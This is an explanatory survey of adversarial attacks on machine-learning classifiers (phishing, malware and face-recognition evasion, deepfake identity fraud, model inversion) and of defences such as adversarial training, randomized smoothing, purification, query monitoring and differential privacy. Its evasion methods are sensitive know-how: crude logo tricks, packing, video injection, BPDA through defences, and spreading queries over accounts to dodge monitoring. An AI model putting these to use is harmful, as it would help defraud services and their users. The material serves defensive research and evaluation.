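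| Trained perturbation generator | Wrong labels for many images | Parameters of the target or of a similar model | None with those parameters, or hundreds of thousands to keep retraining a substitute | Thousands of images | 15 minutes to several days of training, then almost none | Usually within ε | Sometimes the same pattern on many images | Many wrong decisions |
| Input made from scratch | A realistic input that gets the wrong label or matches someone else | Parameters, or the target's answers | None with parameters, up to hundreds of thousands with labels | A large image collection or a ready-made generator | Hundreds of steps to three days per input | Must look real to anyone who checks | No original to compare it with | Wrong decisions, entry to other people's accounts |
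| Inversion | A picture of a person or class in the training data | Parameters, scores or labels | None with parameters, thousands to millions with labels | Public images like the private ones | Training a generator, then a search per person | None, since the attacker keeps the image | None with parameters, otherwise a long run of queries | Loss of privacy |

Query counts don't measure the attacker's own work. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) analysed a 2021 contest in which entrants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning pair used the fewest queries but took 42 days, part of which they spent watching their rivals' scores. Someone working alone took third place in 12 days with 608 queries. The team that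 sent 9,982 queries had automated them and probably did the least work by hand.

The black-box figures also depend on the attacker being able to see how the model responds. Apruzzese and colleagues draw on Facebook's own experience to describe the four layers of checks that a spammer's post must pass. These look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour, and finally forbidden content. The image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack are in the last layer. A blocked spammer normally can't tell which layer stopped the post, and so learns little about the classifier. The first layer would probably also detect thousands of rapid queries.

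### A road sign and an identity photograph

An attacker who wants cars to misread an existing stop sign can't choose the object, and the cars give her no scores. She therefore needs the parameters of their vision model or a good substitute model, and her pattern has to work at many distances and angles. Training a generator for a single sign would waste her time, and she would have to replace the sign to use an input made from scratch. She leaves physical evidence, but one wrong decision by a car could cause a crash.

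Someone opening an account under a false name has much more freedom. He can perturb his own photograph, generate a face, or submit a real picture of the victim. He is limited mainly by the number of attempts, because each one may leave a record of a device, a phone number and a face. If he has a copy of the face-matching software, he can test images on it without leaving these records, then submit only one that works. Inversion would give him a picture of the victim if the target model had learned that person's face, but finding a photograph online is usually easier.

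### How much freedom real attackers have

Research on defences has mostly concentrated on attackers with less freedom than either of these two. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers assumed an attacker who receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a norm budget ε. They ask which real attackers face such limits and describe five levels of freedom an attacker might have.

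| Level | Starting point | What the input has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | An input the attacker did not choose | Look identical to the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | An input the attacker did not choose | Keep its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything | Look real to a person | A disguise that has to fool a camera while guards patrol |
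| Content-constrained input | Anything | Carry a message or perform a function | Spam, or malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Fool the model | A face shown to a stolen phone |

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. For example, viewers of a pirated match will put up with cropping or a wide border. A subtle change may help an attacker by delaying discovery, but she can still use an obvious one if the subtle one fails.

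They also asked whether an attacker would bother to attack the model. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Designers of self-driving cars already have to allow for missing signs, because the wind blows them down. A person may review a speed camera's picture, so a driver avoiding the cameras would do better with a spray that overexposes the number plate in photographs than with a plate that only software misreads.

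In the simplest attack in the paper, a *test set attack*, the attacker submits unmodified inputs and hopes that the model gets one wrong. Against a classifier that is 95% accurate, she needs 20 random images on average to find an error. Defences against perturbations often lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, and if accuracy falls to 87%, she needs about eight. A test set attack helps only an attacker who can use any error, so it would not help the man with the false identity, who needs a match with one particular person.

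Gilmer and colleagues then tested the MNIST contest's network, which had kept at least 88% accuracy against every listed attack. Its accuracy fell to zero when they changed the background without limit but left each digit and the pixels next to it alone. Another attack, which drew a line across the digit at a random angle, needed no knowledge of the network and took a median of six queries to cause an error.

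*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) raised the same doubt two years later, saying it was unclear how the usual perturbation rules apply to deployed vision models or to other kinds of data.

### The case for testing small changes

One reason to study small perturbations is that a program can measure them easily and score thousands of attacks without human judges. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended perturbations within a norm budget as a toy problem, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones. This had not happened by 2018. The best defences were trained directly on the kind of perturbation used to test them, and they seemed not to help against other kinds of attack.

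Another reason is that an attacker with more freedom can still make a small change. Let S(x) be the set of inputs that an attacker may submit in place of x, and let R(S) be the share of inputs for which the target labels every member of S(x) correctly. Then:

if S_small(x) ⊆ S_large(x) for every x, then R(S_large) ≤ R(S_small)

A model with only 10% accuracy against the worst perturbations within ε can have at most 10% accuracy against the worst inputs in any larger set that includes them. But high accuracy within ε does not guarantee any accuracy on the larger set, as the drop from 88% to zero on MNIST shows.

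This argument covers which errors exist but not whether an attacker can find them. A model may mislabel some point within ε of every photograph, yet a criminal without access to its gradients may find it easier to crop the picture. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper, disagreed with his colleagues' argument that a classifier should be easier to attack if it makes mistakes over a larger volume of the input space. He replied that an attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. FGSM finds one predictable point near each image, so the errors it exploits take up no volume, yet it fools most undefended models.

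In Goodfellow's view, the frequency of attacks matters. For one pair of models the paper discusses, a developer should prefer the defended model only if attackers using the tested method are present at least 7.1% of the time.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give a general formula. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a robust model has accuracy A − z, and a fraction p of inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes errors on attacked inputs only as often as on others. If each ordinary error costs c_n and each successful attack costs c_a, the two models cost the same when:

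c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z)

With equal costs, this simplifies to z = A·p. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model may lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, this limit rises to about 8.7 points. The limit therefore depends heavily on c_a. This version leaves out the extra cost of training a robust model.

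Raff and colleagues also rate attacks by how practical they are against an average company. They call white-box attacks impractical, because someone who already has the model and its training data usually has an easier way to do harm. For example, an intruder in a hospital's computers could change a patient's record instead of perturbing the scan. They rate perturbation attacks with partial knowledge or query access as realistic, though they cite a test in which imperfect knowledge cut the success rate from 100% to 33% or less. They consider inversion through queries possible but think existing privacy techniques can solve the problem.

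The researchers based these ratings on their own judgment. They make exceptions for stolen models and for software that runs on customers' computers, where an attacker can take it apart. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, attackers already have white-box access.

### What phishers did to one detector

Apruzzese and colleagues searched for signs that criminals use the attacks described in research papers. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two of them, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

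They then examined the records of a commercial phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to check pages for copied logos, login forms and other signs. They focused on the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most often in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain, sending them to human analysts. The researchers looked through screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they found 100, after about 4,600 pages.

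The tactics in those 100 pages were simple. Phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, used cropping on 20, stretched the logo on 11, and used masking on three. Sixteen pages had no company name, and 13 had no logo. The counts add up to more than 100 because some pages combined tactics. Many of these tricks stop software from reading text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades.

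The sample supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. It contains only pages that made the detector uncertain, so it excludes any attack that made the detector confidently accept a page as legitimate. The researchers also chose the pages by eye, so they would have missed perturbations too faint for people to see. They studied one company's detector for one month.

Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot be certain how the phishers made the pages, since only the phishers could confirm it. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reused the pages to study what users notice, repeats this caveat. Vassilev and colleagues state without it that the attackers did not use optimisation. The pages do show that crude changes can confuse a commercial detector, so phishers have little reason to use anything more elaborate.

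### Malware and network intrusions

Researchers carried out the best-documented evasions of commercial malware detectors. Vassilev and colleagues list attacks on Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email protection. They also list attacks, reported by Palo Alto Networks, on a detector for malware's command traffic and another for domain names that botnets generate. They say these demonstrations did not lead to attacks in the wild. In the Cylance case, researchers took the product apart, found the list it used to avoid flagging legitimate programs, and added text from that list to malicious files, the same approach as the 2004 trick of adding innocent words to spam.

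Packing, which hides a program's contents until it runs, is an easier option for criminals than MalGAN or GAMMA. Raff and colleagues write that easily available packers get past all modern antivirus systems. MalGAN and GAMMA may also produce files that evade a detector, but a malware author needs them only when packing stops working.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested an attack that uses gradients to find promising changes to a file, then tries many of them and keeps the best. According to the paper, a real attacker might skip the gradients and choose changes at random. This attacker would still be searching for an input that fools the model, so an attack can use adversarial examples without any gradient calculations.

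*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients against systems that detect intruders from network traffic. Outsiders normally can't query these systems, and the features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. Records of attacks probably undercount the successful ones, because an intrusion that a detector misses doesn't raise an alarm.

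### Fake faces in identity checks

Attackers often target face recognition. ID.me detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its system in late 2020, including some that used masks and deepfakes. That count excludes the attempts it missed and doesn't show how many succeeded. Vassilev and colleagues report at least one success. According to US federal prosecutors, a man wore various wigs and verified fake driver's licences through ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

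Masks, wigs and most deepfakes require no knowledge of the face-recognition model. To make a *generic deepfake*, a fraudster uses ordinary face-swapping software and a picture of the victim, and could use it against any identity service. To make a *tuned deepfake*, she also uses the scores, labels or gradients of the target model, or of a substitute, to adjust the image until the target accepts it. Only the tuned deepfake is an adversarial attack in the sense of the table above.

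In August 2026, Spanish police arrested a man in Murcia who appears to have used generic deepfakes. According to Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026), he joined video calls with a company that issues electronic signatures, held up forged identity cards, and used software that changed his face to match the photograph on each card. He lit the cards with coloured bulbs to imitate their holograms. Europa Press's *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* adds that the software lagged for about a second during one call, and staff saw his real face.

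Police counted 38 attempts using more than 30 people's identities, but have not said how many succeeded. Because the attacker used at least 31 identities, he made at most eight attempts with any one of them. Even the most efficient score-based attacks need dozens of queries, so he was probably not using these attempts to search for an image that the company's software would accept. He could have tuned the faces on a substitute model beforehand, but neither account mentions this.

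Broader figures show rapid growth without separating the two kinds of deepfake:

- Interpol found that AI played a part in 55% of the cybercrimes reported in Africa in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification*. "AI" here covers much more than deepfakes.
- Entrust, which sells identity checks, recorded 165% more deepfake attacks in the year to September 2026, or one every three minutes, as Biometric Update's *Entrust* reports. That is about 175,000 in a year, all on Entrust's own services.
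- iProov, another seller, reported a 741% rise in injection attacks on Apple's iOS devices in 2025, according to The Paypers' *iProov 2026 Threat Report*. The article gives no number of attacks, so the rise may start from a small base.

Both companies profit from concern about deepfakes, and a seller that improves its detection will also record more attacks.

In an injection attack, the fraudster feeds a video file directly into the checking software in place of the camera's picture. Printing and photographing an image destroys most faint perturbations. An injected file avoids both steps and gives the fraudster control over individual pixels, so injection would make a tuned deepfake more practical. But injection also works with a generic deepfake or a genuine recording, so its growth is not evidence that fraudsters have begun to tune their images.

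Some fraudsters use real recordings of their victims instead of fake faces. La Voz de Galicia's *Desarticulan una trama con 37 víctimas que suplantaba identidades para hacer apuestas* (2026) reports that Spain's Guardia Civil broke up a group suspected of opening betting accounts in other people's names. The group advertised false jobs and asked applicants for copies of their identity documents and videos of themselves. Investigators have identified 37 victims, and the case began when one of them received a tax demand for winnings he had never received. Even an error-free face matcher would have accepted these recordings, because each video showed the person on the document.

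## Which defences work against which attack?

Each defence depends on an assumption about the attacker and may give no protection against attackers who do not fit it. For example, a face login trained to resist small perturbations may still accept a fraudster's recording of a legitimate user.

| Defence | Attack it addresses | Assumption about the attacker | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
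| Adversarial training | Small perturbations | Keeps to the norm and budget used in training | Accuracy can fall to almost nothing |
| Randomized smoothing | Small perturbations | Moves a given input less than a proven L2 distance | The proof does not apply |
| Purification | Small perturbations | Cannot compute gradients through the cleaning step | Many perturbations survive the cleaning |
| Rate limits and query monitoring | Black-box attacks, extraction | Has few accounts and sends similar queries | The attack takes longer or goes unnoticed |
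| Coarser outputs | Score-based attacks | Needs scores | The attacker uses labels and more queries |
| Differential privacy | Inversion | Wants to learn about one record among many | A class built from one person's photographs stays exposed |
| Liveness checks | Lookalike faces | Holds a fake up to the camera | An injected video bypasses the camera |

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

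In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network while training it and teaches it the true labels of the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues, whom *Auto-ART* (2026) credits with formalising the method, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ: E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds. In practice the developer alternates between the two:

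1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Run a few steps of PGD on them against the current network.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images.
4. Return to step 1 and attack the changed network afresh.

With three steps of PGD, each round takes three extra gradient calculations, so training costs about four times as much as usual.

Adversarial training works only if the inner attack comes close to the worst perturbation. A single FGSM step may not, which helps explain why the MNIST network trained with FGSM at ε = 0.15 resisted direct attacks better than transferred ones. Even a thorough search can miss a perturbation that changes the label if it maximises the loss. Suppose one perturbation gives the true label a probability of 0.40 and two other labels 0.30 each, while another gives the true label 0.45 and one other label 0.50. The first has the higher loss (0.92 versus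 0.80), but only the second changes the predicted label. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, argues for treating adversarial training as a non-zero-sum game, in which attacker and developer optimise different quantities.

### The best scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if one is on record. The CIFAR-10 rows below show its standings in April 2026. The ImageNet row comes from Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), an analysis of 186 RobustBench entries.

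| Data and L-infinity budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best entry, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best entry, Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Even the best CIFAR-10 network mislabels about one attacked image in four, so an attacker who can choose among images would need to try about four on average to find one that works.

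Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 came with generated training images. The best network trained on 300 million of them, or 6,000 for every real image in the training set. RobustBench lists two similar networks from a 2024 paper, *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*. The one trained without generated images has 57.09% robust accuracy, and the one trained with 20 million has 67.73%, although it has fewer layers. Its ordinary accuracy is also higher, at 92.16% compared with 85.31%.

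The quality of the images seems to matter as well as their number. A 2021 WideResNet-70-16 trained on 100 million generated images reached 66.10%. A 2023 network of the same type trained on half as many, from a better diffusion model, reached 70.69%, though other parts of the training may also have differed. Generated images probably help because a network can otherwise memorise attacked versions of a small training set. The generated images don't extend the defence to other kinds of attack, since the developer perturbs them within the same budget as the real ones.

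### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Papers on defences rarely report the same network's accuracy without the defence. Bunzel found that the 30 ImageNet entries were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than undefended networks of the same architecture. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 the average gap was 7.6 points, and on CIFAR-100 it was 17.5. The CIFAR comparisons are less certain because many use a related architecture where nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

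These figures allow a more realistic version of Raff and colleagues' break-even formula from the previous section. Their formula assumed that a robust model makes errors on attacked inputs only as often as on others. If its accuracy under attack is R instead, the defended and undefended models cost the same when:

p / (1 − p) = c_n·z / (c_a·R)

The ImageNet entries have an average R of 46.7%. If such a network loses 8.5 points of ordinary accuracy (z), and a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, the network is worth using only if attacks make up more than 15% of inputs. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to 1.8%. Both thresholds assume that every attack stays within 4/255 and would have fooled the undefended model.

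### Scores that fell under an adapted attack

AutoAttack attacks every network in the same way, while an adaptive attack is designed to break one particular defence, using full knowledge of how it works. The results for MeanSparse, an addition to already robust networks, show how much the choice of attack can matter.

MeanSparse flattens small variations in a network's internal features, which weakens perturbations as they pass through. It also flattens the gradient that an attacker needs. An attacker can get round this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence forwards but replaces the flattening step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The table compares three networks with and without MeanSparse, using RobustBench's results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

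| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In tests with AutoAttack alone, adding MeanSparse seemed to improve each of the three networks' accuracy under attack by one to two points. Under an attack adapted to MeanSparse, all three did slightly worse than without it. The 62.12% record for ImageNet also belongs to a network with MeanSparse and was measured with AutoAttack alone, so an adapted attack would probably lower it.

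Other defences lost more accuracy. A network based on differential equations fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added attacks prepared on the model its developers had built it from. Four networks from 2019 and 2020 papers on robustness are near the bottom of the CIFAR-10 list, with less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Perturbations measured by another norm

Adversarial training relies on the attacker measuring changes the way the developer did. An L-infinity limit of 4/255 on a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels allows an L2 change of up to 6.1. An attacker limited only to that L2 change could switch 37 brightness values from minimum to maximum, changing each by 64 times as much as the training allowed.

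A network's design affects how well its robustness carries over to attacks not used in training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) took several networks whose first layer cuts the image into patches and replaced that layer with a few convolutional layers. This improved robustness to the L-infinity attacks used in training, and improved it even more for L1 and L2 attacks, which were not used.

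No defended model does well against every attack at once. *Auto-ART* cites MultiRobustBench, a benchmark by Dai and others that ran nine attacks at 20 strengths on 16 models. Worst-case accuracy across all of them was below random guessing. That result depends on the maximum attack strength tested, but it is consistent with Gilmer and colleagues' finding that the MNIST contest's network collapsed when they changed only the background.

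### Robust networks and generated images

Song and colleagues' generated digits had already fooled adversarially trained and certified MNIST classifiers. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers with images from BigGAN, a generator that draws ImageNet classes. For each image they chose two classifiers, f₁ and f₂, gave each its own class, A or B, and searched BigGAN's inputs for a picture on which the two would disagree:

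minimise over z: −log f₁(A | G(z)) − log f₂(B | G(z))

The search used an evolutionary algorithm that needs only the classifiers' probabilities. It tested 22 candidates per round for at most 500 rounds, or 11,000 images. Sixty people then labelled the resulting 1,008 images, and ten of them chose between A and B for each image.

Each classifier's labels matched people's labels between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images designed to attack that classifier. Predicting a participant's label from the other participants' majority choice was right 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' match rate stayed near 50% even for images that all ten people labelled the same way.

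The average had to be 50%, because the two classifiers always disagree and a person can side with only one. The individual pairings are more informative. No classifier stood out in them, as people sided with each one between 42% and 58% of the time. A classifier that shared people's sense of the categories would have agreed with them about 86% of the time, and its rivals would have agreed much less often.

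The experiment's design does not predetermine the results for classifiers that were not used in the search. Seventeen other robust networks agreed with individual people on 67.3% of the images on average, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often.

Reznik and colleagues did not test undefended networks, so their study does not show whether adversarial training helped. Earlier work they cite on MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggests that it can, because people tended to agree with the robust network when its answer differed from an ordinary network's. Reznik and colleagues argue that the remaining gap exists because adversarial training sets a network's answers only near natural photographs, and does not directly teach it where the boundaries between categories should be elsewhere.

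### Randomized smoothing and its certificate

A certified defence relies on a proof instead of tests against known attacks. Randomized smoothing, which *Auto-ART* credits to Cohen and others, can certify almost any classifier. The developer makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every brightness value, classifies each copy, and outputs the most common label.

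Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with an L2 norm below R can then change the output, where:

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

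The proof works because a perturbation of size r shifts the noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and raises p_B to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations, which brings both probabilities to one half. Any smaller shift leaves the original label more probable.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the developer estimates it from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the developer can claim with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of about 1.2. Testing 100,000 copies takes a hundred times the computation but raises the radius to only about 1.9, even if they all get the same label. A larger σ also increases the radius, but noise with σ = 0.5 already changes a typical brightness value by half the full range, which makes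 many images hard to classify.

An L2 perturbation of size 0.64, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each value by less than half a brightness level. A certificate with this radius therefore guarantees almost nothing against an attacker who can change every value by 4/255, which is four brightness levels.

Developers can also certify an L-infinity budget with other methods, but these greatly reduce accuracy. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network from 2020 that is provably robust on 32.24% of images at 8/255. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 32.64%, so the proof covered nearly all the images on which the network was actually robust. However, the network labelled only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly.

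The certificate is a statement about the neighbourhood of one input. If g is the smoothed classifier, it guarantees that:

g(x + δ) = g(x) whenever ‖δ‖₂ < R

The certificate does not use the true label o(x). For a photograph from a labelled test set, the developer knows o(x) and can check that g(x) matches it. An image made from scratch has no such label. Suppose a generator draws a digit that everyone reads as a 3, and the smoothed classifier labels 90% of the image's noisy copies "8". With the numbers above, the certificate again has a radius of 0.64, and it proves that every image within that distance will also get the wrong label, "8".

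### Cleaning the input before classification

Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a generative model to clean its input. Defense-GAN relies on a GAN trained on clean images. Given an input x, it searches for the latent code whose image comes closest to it:

minimise over z: ‖G(z) − x‖₂²

The classifier then labels G(z) instead of x. Since the generator has learned to produce clean images, it should be unable to reproduce a faint adversarial pattern.

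DiffPure uses a diffusion model. It first adds noise n to the attacked image, x + δ, and then runs the denoising process to recover a clean picture:

x_noisy = √a·(x + δ) + √(1 − a)·n

The number a lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller a means more noise. With a = 0.9 and brightness values from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks slightly to 0.030, while the noise has a typical size of 0.32. The noise hides most of the perturbation, and the diffusion model reconstructs the image from what remains. There must be enough noise to hide the perturbation, but not so much that it erases details the classifier needs.

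Both methods are strongest against an attacker who prepares a perturbation for the classifier alone. One who knows about the purifier can treat it and the classifier as a single long network and run PGD through both. She then meets three obstacles:

- *Memory.* According to *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), tracking an exact gradient through five consecutive denoising steps of a 2-gigabyte diffusion model can take 25 gigabytes. DiffPure's developers proposed a way to compute the gradient with constant memory, but it saves no time.
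- *Randomness.* The purifier draws new noise on every run, so a perturbation that works once may fail the next time. The attacker has to average the gradient over several runs. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a new diffusion purifier, tests it with 20 draws per step.
- *Steps without a useful gradient.* BPDA can replace these, but it may be hard to find a stand-in that works well.

An attacker who skimps on any of these will make the purifier look stronger than it is. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes purification as particularly vulnerable to adaptive attacks when testers compute the gradients accurately.

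Recent tests support this, though most are small. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports an attack on a weakened purifier with only nine diffusion steps, few enough to compute exact gradients. The test started with 64 correctly classified images, and after 100 steps of PGD the estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or nine images. A successful attack on diffusion purifiers took two days on two high-end graphics processors.

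*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers that clean web pages before an AI agent acts on them. The attack used exact gradients and averaged over the noise. A longer run on 20 pages, with an added restart, lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 2.5 percentage points and another's by 15, so the first estimate for the second purifier had been too high. With a perturbation budget of 128/255, half the brightness range, the two purifiers kept 30% and 35% accuracy. A change that large could wipe out most of what a page shows, so the attack probably missed some perturbations that would have worked.

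The purifier's randomness also makes test results hard to interpret. Suppose a purifier causes an error on 2% of runs with a particular clean image. Over 100 runs, the chance of at least one error is 87%, even without an attack. A tester who counts any failure as a successful attack would greatly understate the defence's accuracy on one attempt. But a fraudster who can submit the same picture many times also benefits from these errors, so a login system that uses a random purifier should limit the number of attempts.

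Purification does little against images generated from scratch. A realistic generated image has no added pattern to remove, and a purifier is designed to return an image that resembles its input. If the classifier mislabels a clean-looking image of a shark on sand, it will probably mislabel the purified version too.

### Making a model harder to probe

A provider can defend against query-based attacks without changing the model, by limiting how often each customer can query it. If an online service allows each account 100 queries a day, a label-only attack that needs 20,000 queries would take 200 days from one account, but only two days from 100 accounts. The limit therefore works best where accounts are hard to get, for example at a bank that checks its customers' identities. Query limits don't stop the most efficient score-based attacks, which need only dozens of queries, or attacks that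 the attacker prepares on a substitute model.

In query monitoring, the provider stores a compact fingerprint of each recent query and compares each new fingerprint with the stored ones to find related inputs. Honest customers mostly send unrelated pictures, whereas an attack such as HopSkipJumpAttack sends thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. If too many fingerprints are very similar, the provider can block the account or return misleading answers.

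Comparing queries to detect an attack works only if the attacker's queries resemble each other and the provider can connect them. She can spread them over many accounts, which defeats a system that compares queries only within an account. She can also crop or rotate each query to change its fingerprint, although the target's answers then become less useful to her search. Model extraction is harder to spot because the attacker wants varied images. False alarms limit how strict the provider can be, since consecutive frames of an honest customer's video also look alike. With a million honest queries a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 false alarms daily.

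Providers can also make outputs coarser. If raising one pixel by 0.01 raises Alice's score from 0.40 to 0.43, reporting two decimal places reveals the change, while rounding to the nearest tenth hides it. A provider can go further and return only the label.

Coarser outputs make attacks harder but don't prevent them, since HopSkipJumpAttack, Papernot and colleagues' substitute attack and the inversion attack BREP-MI all work with labels alone. They help most alongside a strict query limit, because they can increase the number of queries an attacker needs from dozens to thousands.

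### Protecting training data from inversion

Several defences against inversion train the model to keep less information about its inputs. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) disputes the reasoning behind them and argues that non-robust features protect the training data. If a network relies on patterns that people do not notice, a search for the image it most strongly classifies as Alice will tend to produce those patterns instead of her face.

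The paper also ran AutoAttack on face-recognition networks with these defences. At a budget of 0.031, every defence compared on FaceScrub photographs had zero robust accuracy. One of them, MID, kept 88.8% accuracy against Square Attack but almost none against Auto-PGD, so testing with only Square Attack, which is gradient-free, would have made it seem robust. The undefended network also scored zero, so results at this budget cannot show which network relies most on non-robust features. The paper therefore repeats the test with much smaller budgets, down to 0.00001.

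If the thesis is right, adversarial training could expose more of the training data, because it teaches a network to ignore non-robust features. A developer who uses it to protect a face login against perturbations should then test the login again for model inversion.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee that does not depend on the attacker's method. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible trained models:

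P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^b · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The privacy budget b limits how much one record can change the result. Researchers usually write it as ε, but it is unrelated to the perturbation budget. At b = 1, including a record can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. At b = 8, the factor is nearly 3,000, which is a very weak guarantee. Practical versions also allow a small probability that the limit fails.

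To train a network this way, the developer computes a separate gradient for each training example, shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C to that length, sums the results, and adds random noise before updating the parameters. Shortening limits how much one example can contribute, and the noise makes it harder to tell whether that example was used.

The same two steps reduce accuracy. For a network with 11 million parameters, a batch of 256 images, and noise of standard deviation C on each parameter, the sum of the gradients has a length of at most 256C, while the noise has a length of about 3,300C. Because the noise points in a new direction each time, some of it averages out over many batches, but the network learns more slowly and tends to miss rare patterns. Larger batches and larger training sets help.

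The guarantee protects one record, but a face login may have learned from 100 photographs of Alice. For a group of k records the factor becomes e^(kb), so at b = 1 the factor for all 100 photographs is e¹⁰⁰, which is too large to give any protection. The developer could instead define a record as everything about one person. But if the system would identify a photograph as Alice 0.1% of the time without having learned from her pictures, then at b = 1 it could do so at most 0.27% of the time after learning from them, so it could not hide what Alice looks like and still recognise her reliably.

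Raff and colleagues' view that existing privacy techniques can solve inversion is too optimistic for classifiers with one class per person. Differential privacy suits a model whose classes each cover many people, such as one that diagnoses a disease from scans, because the model can learn the common signs without depending on any one patient.

### Checking for a live person

A liveness check tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. Active checks require the person to do something, such as turn their head or follow a moving dot. Passive checks examine the picture for signs of a fake, such as the texture of paper, the glow of a screen or a lack of depth. Both can stop a fraudster who holds up a printed master face or a picture reconstructed from the model. They are less effective against Sharif and colleagues' glasses, because the wearer is alive and can turn their head when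 asked, though a check may detect the flat printed frames.

Laboratories test these checks by presenting photographs, screens and masks to the camera. They report the share of fakes accepted and the share of real people rejected. The international standard for such tests is ISO/IEC 30107-3. If a laboratory tries 150 fakes and none gets through, the true acceptance rate for fakes of that kind could still be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who made 38 attempts, as the man in Murcia did, would have a 54% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. The result also doesn't apply to kinds of fake that the laboratory did not try.

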